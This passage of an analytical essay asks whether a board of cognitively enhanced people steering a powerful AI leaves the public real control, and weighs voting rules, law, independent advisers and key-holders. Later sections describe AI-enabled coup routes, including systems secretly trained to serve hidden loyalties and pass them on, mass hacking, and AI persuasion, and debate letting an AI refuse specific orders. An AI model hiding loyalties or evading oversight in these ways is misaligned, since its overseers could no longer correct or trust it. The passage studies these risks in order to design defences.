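Benson-Tilsen also expects society to be worse at regulating such people. Schools, courts and customs developed to deal with people of ordinary ability. Others might struggle to understand what extremely intelligent people were doing, detect their lies, change their minds or punish them. Persecuting enhanced people could make this worse by leaving them isolated and bitter.

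Unenhanced people might lose faith in their own future and in having a say. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if people feel helpless, they may stop holding values that they see no way to act on. They would then lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Suppose an electorate has 200,000 enhanced adults and about 9.8 million unenhanced adults, and 90% of the enhanced adults vote, all for the same candidate. If 60% of unenhanced adults vote, those 180,000 enhanced votes can overturn an unenhanced majority of up to about 51.5%. If discouragement cuts unenhanced turnout to 20%, they can overturn a majority of up to about 54.6%.

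Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone will be allowed to use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Even with open access, the first cohort would be small because the technology would be new, but later cohorts would dilute its influence. In the country with the nine-seat board, 2% of adults are enhanced and nothing guarantees that others will follow. The first cohort there could be the only one, so his worries apply more strongly than they would under open access.

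They apply less if the enhancement is weak, though a belief in their superiority might still unite enhanced people. One warning sign is that the six vote together on questions that divide both the other 200,000 enhanced adults and everyone else. Another is a growing gap in turnout between enhanced and unenhanced voters.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Jefferson and colleagues argue that enhancement could make democracy work better. They describe civic virtues as the qualities a person needs to be a good citizen, including political knowledge, tolerance, solidarity and a willingness to take part. If cognitive enhancement helped people learn, it would increase their political knowledge. They cite research in which better-informed people are more tolerant and more likely to vote and attend local meetings, and studies suggesting that education causes some of this. Enhancement might therefore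 make people better neighbours to the unenhanced.

The evidence is about schooling, and nobody knows whether drugs or embryo selection would have the same effect. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that people can use intelligence to defend their prejudices. They also respond to the objection that doctors have prescribed methylphenidate for decades without any visible improvement in public life, arguing that nobody has combined such drugs with intensive civic education.

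They consider what happens if only an elite is enhanced and uses its political skill for its own benefit. They answer that governments could spread enhancement more evenly, that better-informed people tend to be more cooperative, and that groups often share interests. If one group campaigns for sound economic management, for example, nearly everyone gains. This is a fair reply about the economy or the environment, but it doesn't apply to the medicine vote, where the enhanced could gain only what others lost.

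Other parts of Jefferson and colleagues' argument count against a board like this one. They say that enhancing only a country's leaders wouldn't be enough, because voters would still have to watch for corruption, and watching enhanced leaders would take ability. They also treat the worry that enhanced scientists would create new problems faster than citizens could understand them as a reason to enhance citizens widely. A country that enhances 2% of its adults gets the faster science without the abler electorate. They also cite an old finding that voters dislike candidates whose IQ is more than about 20 points above their own. If that holds, few people like the heavily edited man would win a seat in an open election.

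AI tools might narrow the gap without any enhancement, as they did when novice tutors using an AI outperformed experienced tutors who had the same help. People gained about half a standard deviation on average from generative AI, which is roughly what selecting among ten embryos with today's best genetic score would add to IQ. The two gains are measured on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but an AI adviser might help an unenhanced voter as much in practice as a modest enhancement would.

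However, enhanced people could use the same tools, so the gap would shrink only if the tools helped weaker users more. The chatbot experiments make that doubtful when the AI is wrong. If the voters' adviser were the board's own AI, the board would control what voters learned about it, so answering test questions better would not give the public more influence over the board.

### What enhancement adds, and what people could win back

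The mechanisms differ in how much they owe to enhancement.

| Mechanism | Advanced AI, no enhancement | Enhancement worth 7 IQ points | Enhancement like the heavily edited man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven uptake | Does not arise | Small gap, which could grow over generations | Wide gap within one generation |
| Lost leverage | Arises in full | No change | No change |
| Lost understanding | Arises if critics rely on the same AI | No change | Unenhanced critics also cannot follow the board |
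| Cohesive first cohort | Any ruling clique can stick together | Shared belief in superiority may strengthen it | Outsiders also struggle to understand or restrain it |

If the six members have only today's enhancements, the main danger to everyone else comes from AI. An unenhanced clique would pose nearly the same threat, as the substitution test suggested. But large enhancements would make it harder for unenhanced people to expose or resist what the board did.

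Some of these losses would be easier to reverse than others. Discouraged voters could return at the next election. Parents who had refused enhancement could change their minds, but their enhanced children wouldn't be old enough to vote for a generation, and families that had already selected for several generations would still be ahead. Critics could regain their understanding if they could get an AI that didn't belong to the board, unless the board's reasoning had gone beyond what they could follow even with that AI's help.

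Lost leverage is the hardest to recover. Kulveit and colleagues fear the loss could become effectively irreversible, because people would need influence to regain it. Suppose the public votes to dismiss the nine-seat board and the six enhanced members refuse to go. If the country still relies on 20,000 police officers, 19,600 of them unenhanced, and on millions of taxpayers, the six will probably have to leave. If machines that obey the board do the policing and generate the revenue, the vote has no effect unless the six decide to respect it.

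## Protections that would let the arrangement pass

A public vote to dismiss the nine-seat board gives little protection if the six enhanced members can ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares would guard against bad rulers by picking visibly altruistic people and giving them good institutions. Anyone judging the arrangement also has to ask what would happen if the six became less altruistic, or if whoever picked them had misjudged them. Political philosophers have a measure of freedom that does not depend on how well rulers behave.

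### Non-domination as the measure

Republicanism is a tradition in political philosophy that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the founders of the United States. Its modern defenders, led by Philip Pettit, understand freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", whether or not anyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave-owner who means well and mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, his slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to manage his moods would become freer still. Republicans find this absurd, because the owner could start whipping them at any time.

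Republican theorists try to reduce a master's control over people, either by limiting his power or by making people less dependent on him. Old books of advice for princes were meant to make the master a better person, and choosing kind board members is closer to that approach.

Critics since the eighteenth century have objected that "domination" is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. They would ask what anyone has lost if the six would almost certainly never harm anyone. Pettit answers that people with a very kind master still have a master, even if they can be confident of being left alone. With control of AI, nobody can say how small the risk is either, because nobody has seen how people like the heavily edited man behave in power.

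Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules known to everyone. On a democratic account, the people under the power must control it themselves. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea but does not dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses it.

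The procedural and democratic accounts can disagree about the board. Suppose courts enforced an old law, which no living person voted for, requiring the board to distribute scarce medicine by lottery. On the procedural account, the board would not dominate anyone in distributing medicine, but on the democratic account it might, unless the public could change the law. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state's coercion is not domination if citizens share equally in control over those in power. This is close to the open-procedure reading of human control, which requires that all adults can choose and dismiss the people who steer the AI.

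People can share control equally and still lose some decisions. Under Pettit's "tough-luck" test, those who lose should be able to put it down to bad luck, without having reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind it. A lottery for the 150,000 doses would leave about 98.5% of unenhanced adults with nothing, and the six members' plan would leave all of them with nothing. Although the numbers are close, people who lost the lottery would have nobody to resent, whereas under the plan they would get nothing because six people had decided to put them last.

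### What existing law covers

Existing law mostly regulates how people may become enhanced and has few rules on what enhanced people may control. The best-known rule, Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997, the Oviedo Convention), allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) left this wording unchanged. They add that nobody may use an edited embryo to have a child, and that "disease" has its accepted medical meaning. Making the heavily edited man would break the rule in two ways, because the purpose was enhancement and his children could inherit the changes.

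The convention came into force in 1999 and binds only the countries that ratified it. Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined, although both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* points out. The United States and China have not joined either.

Embryo selection does not change anyone's genome, so Article 13 does not cover it. Article 12 limits tests for genetic disease to health purposes, but a score for intelligence is not clearly a test for disease. The Council of Europe also forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease, but that rule does not mention ability. A ban on editing could help an existing elite, because if a country already had 200,000 edited adults, the ban would keep them rare.

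In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. According to a guide by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, the recommendation prohibits open or hidden coercion to use such technology and requires its use at work to be strictly voluntary. It also says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance and that rules on enhancement should not worsen social inequality. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the text is not legally binding, but that it calls on states to prohibit enhancement uses that undermine equal opportunity. A government could use that provision to prevent anyone from making an implant a condition of sitting on the board, but the recommendation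 would not oblige it to.

Chile has gone further with brain data, amending its constitution in 2021 through Law 21.383 to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes how much remains unsettled. The public health authority decided in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary powers. A bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

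A law like Chile's could stop the six from monitoring the brains of voters or police officers. But a member with an implant could use the law to withhold her implant's records, which might be the best evidence of whether she or the AI decided her vote. The country could avoid this by requiring members to consent to inspection before they take a seat.

### A second majority on the board

None of these laws gives the public any say over AI, so a country would have to add protections. The simplest one changes how the board votes. Motions now need five votes out of nine, so the six enhanced members can always pass one on their own. The three unenhanced members are what Pettit calls a sticky minority, a group that others consistently outvote. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) about Pettit's work, gives religious and ethnic minorities as the classic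 examples. These three are an unusual case because they belong to a group that makes up 98% of the adults.

Suppose a new rule requires every motion to win at least two of the three unenhanced votes as well as five votes in total. The Banzhaf index can measure how this changes each voter's power. It considers every combination of yes votes that would pass a motion, and counts a voter as decisive in a combination if the motion would fail without their vote. A voter's index is their share of all the decisive votes.

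Treat the six as a bloc that always votes together, and call the others A, B and C. Under simple majority, every combination that includes the bloc passes, and there are eight of them. The bloc is decisive in all eight, because A, B and C have only three votes between them. The bloc therefore has 100% of the power and each of the others has none. The new rule leaves four combinations that pass:

| Voting yes | Decisive voters |
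|---|---|
| Bloc, A, B | Bloc, A, B |
| Bloc, A, C | Bloc, A, C |
| Bloc, B, C | Bloc, B, C |
| Bloc, A, B, C | Bloc |

The bloc is decisive four times and A, B and C twice each, for a total of ten. The bloc's index is therefore 4/10, or 40%, and the others have 20% each. Any two of the three can now block a motion, but even all three together cannot pass one, because they have only three of the five votes needed. They could stop the six from giving enhanced people priority for medicine, but could not order a lottery.

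The result hardly changes if the six vote separately. An enhanced member is then decisive when exactly four others vote yes and at least two of those four are unenhanced, which can happen in 35 ways. An unenhanced member can be decisive in 99 ways. The six enhanced members together have 210 of the 507 decisive votes, or about 41%.

The index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, and it does not account for who writes the motions or whether a member has changed sides. If A always voted with the six, the bloc would need only B or C, and its index would rise to 60%. If A and B both did so, the rule would have no effect. The six must therefore have no part in appointing, paying or dismissing the other three.

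The rules for failed motions are just as important. If the board cannot agree on how to distribute the medicine, the doses might sit in a warehouse until they expire. A law could require a lottery whenever the board is deadlocked, so that people would still get medicine after a bad plan is blocked. The AI's goals need a default too. If its current goals continued during a deadlock, the six could choose goals once and then refuse every change. The goals should lapse after a fixed period unless the board renews them under the same rule.

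A court could enforce the second majority by declaring motions without it void, and the AI's operators would have to obey the court. The requirement would slow decisions, and two stubborn members might hold out for favours. If the board could amend its own rules by simple majority, the six could remove the protection in one meeting, so somebody else has to hold the power to change it.

### Votes of the whole country

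The electorate could choose and dismiss the board, with one vote for every adult. Changing this rule or the board's voting rules would require two thirds of the votes cast in a referendum. This would block extra votes for the enhanced, as well as a competence test that excluded other people. An electoral commission and the courts would enforce these rules.

The table shows what share of unenhanced voters would have to support a proposal if everyone voted and all enhanced people were in favour.

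| Enhanced share of adults | Unenhanced support needed for a simple majority | Unenhanced support needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 66% |
| 20% | 38% | 58% |
| 40% | 17% | 44% |
| 70% | None | None |

With 2% of the votes, the enhanced could not remove the protection unless about two in three other voters agreed. But they could try to persuade those voters using an AI that is more persuasive than expert debaters. The effect of such persuasion tends to fade, so the country could require two votes a year apart. A single campaign would then be less useful, though the enhanced could use the AI to campaign again before the second vote.

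Equal votes are not enough to protect the enhanced minority, because the other 98% could easily muster a two-thirds vote to take away enhanced people's rights. A constitution can guard against this by barring any majority from changing anyone's basic rights, so that neither group dominates the other. But later generations would then find it hard to correct a mistake in those rules.

The table also shows that unenhanced people's numbers protect them less as enhancement spreads. Requiring a majority of unenhanced voters as well as an overall majority would close this gap for irreversible decisions, such as giving the AI a goal nobody could later change, or letting it make more capable systems that people might be unable to switch off. While the enhanced are only 2%, this rule adds almost no protection in a referendum, because a simple majority already needs 49% of unenhanced voters. It would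 matter much more if the enhanced became 40%.

Separate approval has two practical problems. First, it requires knowing which voters are unenhanced, but no genetic test could reliably identify an adult who had been selected as an embryo, since her parents might have had the same child without screening. Second, Article 11 of the Oviedo Convention prohibits any discrimination based on genetic heritage, so a court might reject separate electoral rolls for edited people or reserved board seats for unedited ones.

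Choosing people by lot avoids both problems. A panel of 100 randomly chosen adults would contain about two enhanced people. The country could require such a panel's approval for irreversible decisions, given only after the panel has heard objections for several months, and could choose the three board members who hold vetoes by lot too. But if enhancement spread, panels would include more enhanced people, and the unenhanced would again lose the protection of their numbers.

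Delay could be dangerous if the AI were already causing harm, so the rules should make stopping it easier than expanding its powers. Any two of the three unenhanced members might be allowed to pause the AI for a month, while starting it on a new irreversible course would need approval from both the board and the public. The pause would only be safe if hospitals and power stations could run without the AI for that long.

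### Explanations and independent advisers

A vote is a weak form of control if nobody understands what they are voting on. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of republican democracy therefore requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, rather than simply appeal to expertise, and to let the public debate them. It also requires that everyone have an equal opportunity to object and that impartial bodies hear the objections.

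In the medicine vote, a duty to explain would force the six to defend putting their own group first when everyone needed the drug equally. But an AI can write a plausible defence of almost anything, and people can find false claims as convincing as true ones, so the explanation would have to pass a test. For each major motion, the three unenhanced members might have to explain its main effects and risks to an independent examiner without using the board's AI. If they could not, the motion would lapse.

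This test would waste some of the enhanced members' ability. Suppose 12 of the AI's 200 proposals in a year failed the test, nine of them sound and three harmful. The country would lose nine benefits to avoid three harms, which is worthwhile only if the average harm is more than three times the average benefit. That seems likely for decisions about a superintelligence's goals and unlikely for road repairs, so the test should apply only to high-stakes decisions.

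Requiring ordinary people's approval would still let the enhanced minority use some of their ability, because many solutions are much easier to check than to find. A person who could not have found a proof may be able to follow it, or trust a simple program that checks every step. Someone like the heavily edited man could design a better shutdown mechanism, and ordinary engineers could test whether it worked. But he could not get approval for a goal whose merits he could explain only to people like himself.

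Advisers could help with the explanations if they did not depend on the board. A story by 80,000 Hours shows how advisers that aren't independent can mislead people. In it, the company that supplies a government council's AI wants approval for a merger. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about it, but most of these are weaker versions of the two merging companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the country. The less advanced models can't detect that the council's systems favour the company that made them.

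So unenhanced people would need an adviser from a different developer, about as capable as the board's AI, with its contract and budget under public control. They would also need to learn afterwards whether its advice had been right. If an AI argued for a harmful plan that the six already supported, it would need two of the three other votes. If it swayed each of the three independently, at the rates Jones and colleagues found for a consistently wrong AI (48% without feedback and 21% with it), it would win at least two votes about 47% of the time without feedback and 11% with it.

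A second powerful AI would be expensive, and it too could escape control or be stolen. The board could also cut its funding or deny it information, so it would need a guaranteed budget, its own computers, and a legal right to see the same documents as the board's AI.

### Access without compulsion

Offering enhancement to everyone would make it harder for one small group to claim that only its members can understand the AI, and would produce more enhanced critics outside the board. One company's screening service costs about $10,000. At that price, a country with 160,000 births a year would pay $640 million a year if 40% of parents accepted, not counting IVF, which would cost much more. The first of those children would take 18 years to reach voting age, so wider access cannot fix the problem with the board soon.

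People must also remain able to refuse enhancement. If good jobs and board seats all required an implant, people would be under pressure to have surgery even though no law ordered it. UNESCO's recommendation against hidden coercion applies well here. Health services and labour inspectors could enforce it, but they could do little about the pressure parents feel when other people's children have an advantage.

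The enhanced could end open access by letting prices rise or letting the best methods stay secret. Even complete access would not be enough for the board to pass the open-procedure reading. If all 10 million adults were enhanced but nobody could dismiss the board's nine members, the other 9,999,991 people would still have no say.

### Machines that refuse, and keys in other hands

Courts, panels and referendums rely on somebody to carry out their decisions. If machines do the policing, the board may need no human police. 80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could use such machines to take power. Developers might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law. Somebody might train the systems to appear normal while secretly serving someone else, and to pass that loyalty on to the systems they help build. An attacker might hack many of them at once. A small force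 could be enough, since a few battalions have carried out coups by persuading other troops not to intervene.

Davidson, who compared human and AI takeovers, wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their AI systems, and have independent groups test whether the systems follow them. They say developers should also audit models for secret loyalties, and secure them well enough that even senior executives cannot tamper with them. To keep a small group from having the best AI to itself, they recommend sharing its capabilities among several independent bodies. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

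In the country with the nine-seat board, an AI that followed such rules would refuse an order to guard the board's offices after the public had voted the members out. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provided when they refused to obey.

An AI that can refuse its human controllers might seem to have a final say of its own, which even the weakest reading of human control forbids. This objection has force if the AI decides for itself what counts as a threat to democracy. It might, for instance, refuse to help arrest people who really were planning a coup because their leader had once held elected office. The rule should therefore be short and name the specific orders the AI can refuse, such as an order to defy a certified election result. The AI should only be able to decline, never to act against its controllers. People would still have written the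 rule, and two thirds of them could change it.

The six could remove this protection by retraining or replacing the AI. Retraining would have to require the second majority on the board, and someone outside the board would have to be able to detect secret training. The most reliable way to ensure this is to keep control of the computing power outside the board, since a very capable AI needs large data centres.

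Suppose the courts, parliament and the electoral commission each hold a key to the data centres, and any two can cut off the board's access. If each had an independent 10% chance of coming under the six members' influence, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single key-holder. The same arithmetic applies if each has a 10% chance of wanting to cut off an innocent board. The protection would be weaker than these figures suggest if all three bodies consulted the same AI or took money from the same donors, because the chances would no longer be independent.

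Human police and soldiers outside the board's command could enforce the key-holders' decision. Keeping enough of them would cost more than using machines, and a country that did so might worry about falling behind rivals. Those forces could also seize power themselves, so no one commander should control all of them. The other protections all depend to some extent on outside control of computing power and force. This control is also the protection most likely to survive if the enhanced want it gone, because they would need other people's help to take it away.

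### Guardians with an end date

Some people may accept less democracy for a while. If the enhanced members were the only people able to make a dangerous AI safe, the public might appoint them as guardians, much as Andrea gave Bob her keys. The appointment would have to come from the public and be temporary.

A term that ends automatically is better than a power of dismissal. If the six stay in office until somebody votes them out, they benefit from every delay, including delays they cause. If their mandate and passwords expire after five years, they can continue only if they win a new vote and the key-holders admit them again. Rome used to appoint dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, until Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. An end date alone could not remove him because he had an army.

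A time limit can also end a useful project too early. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine enhanced researchers working for years or decades. A thirty-year project with five-year terms would need five renewals, and voters might lose patience just before it succeeded. That is a serious drawback if the alternative is extinction, although a public that understood the danger would have a strong reason to renew.

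The country should also forbid its guardians to do anything that would make the hand-back pointless. If they aligned a superintelligence to goals they chose and then resigned on time, the country would get its board back, but the guardians' goals would still shape its future. The guardians would have to hand back control before the decision to switch on such a system, or the public would have to approve the system's goals first.

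Guardians need limits even while they remain in office. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that young children cannot be independent of their parents, but that laws protecting children still reduce parents' arbitrary power. Temporary guardians could likewise steer the AI without having power over elections, courts or who gets medicine.

### The board before and after

The verdicts depend on how many protections the country adopts. The table compares the board as it stands, the same board with only the second-majority rule, and a board with all the protections. In the last case, all adults elect and can dismiss the members.

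| Reading | Simple majority, nobody can dismiss the board | Second majority only | All protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI has the final say | Pass if the members understand the AI's proposals and can refuse them | Same condition | Pass, if high-stakes proposals that nobody can explain lapse |
| Some humans have the final say | Pass on the same condition | Same condition | Pass |
| Humanity has it through an open procedure | Fail | Fail | Pass |
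| Every adult keeps a real share | Fail | Fail | Pass if people can use the explanations, advisers and courts in practice |

The second majority lowers the Banzhaf index from 100% to 40% but doesn't change any verdict. It would probably have prevented the medicine vote, which is a real benefit. But if the other 9.8 million adults cannot choose or dismiss A, B and C, they have only gained three rulers who are more like them. Public election and dismissal make the board pass the open-procedure reading, and outside control of force makes the election result count.

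With all the protections in place, the method of enhancement has little effect on the open-procedure verdict but more on the last reading. Members who had gained 7 IQ points could explain anything they understood, so other people could keep a real share of control. Members like the heavily edited man would have to leave some of their best ideas unused or ask the public to accept them on trust. A country that relaxed the duty to explain for these members might get better decisions, but it would move back towards failing.

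The order in which a country adopts the protections also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove safeguards when they become inconvenient, which is easiest while no one else controls the computers or the police. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a list of measures is enough, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence to AI. Competition would keep pushing governments to replace the human officials and soldiers on whom these protections depend. If a country waited until machines did most of that work, it would need the board's consent to restrict the board's power.
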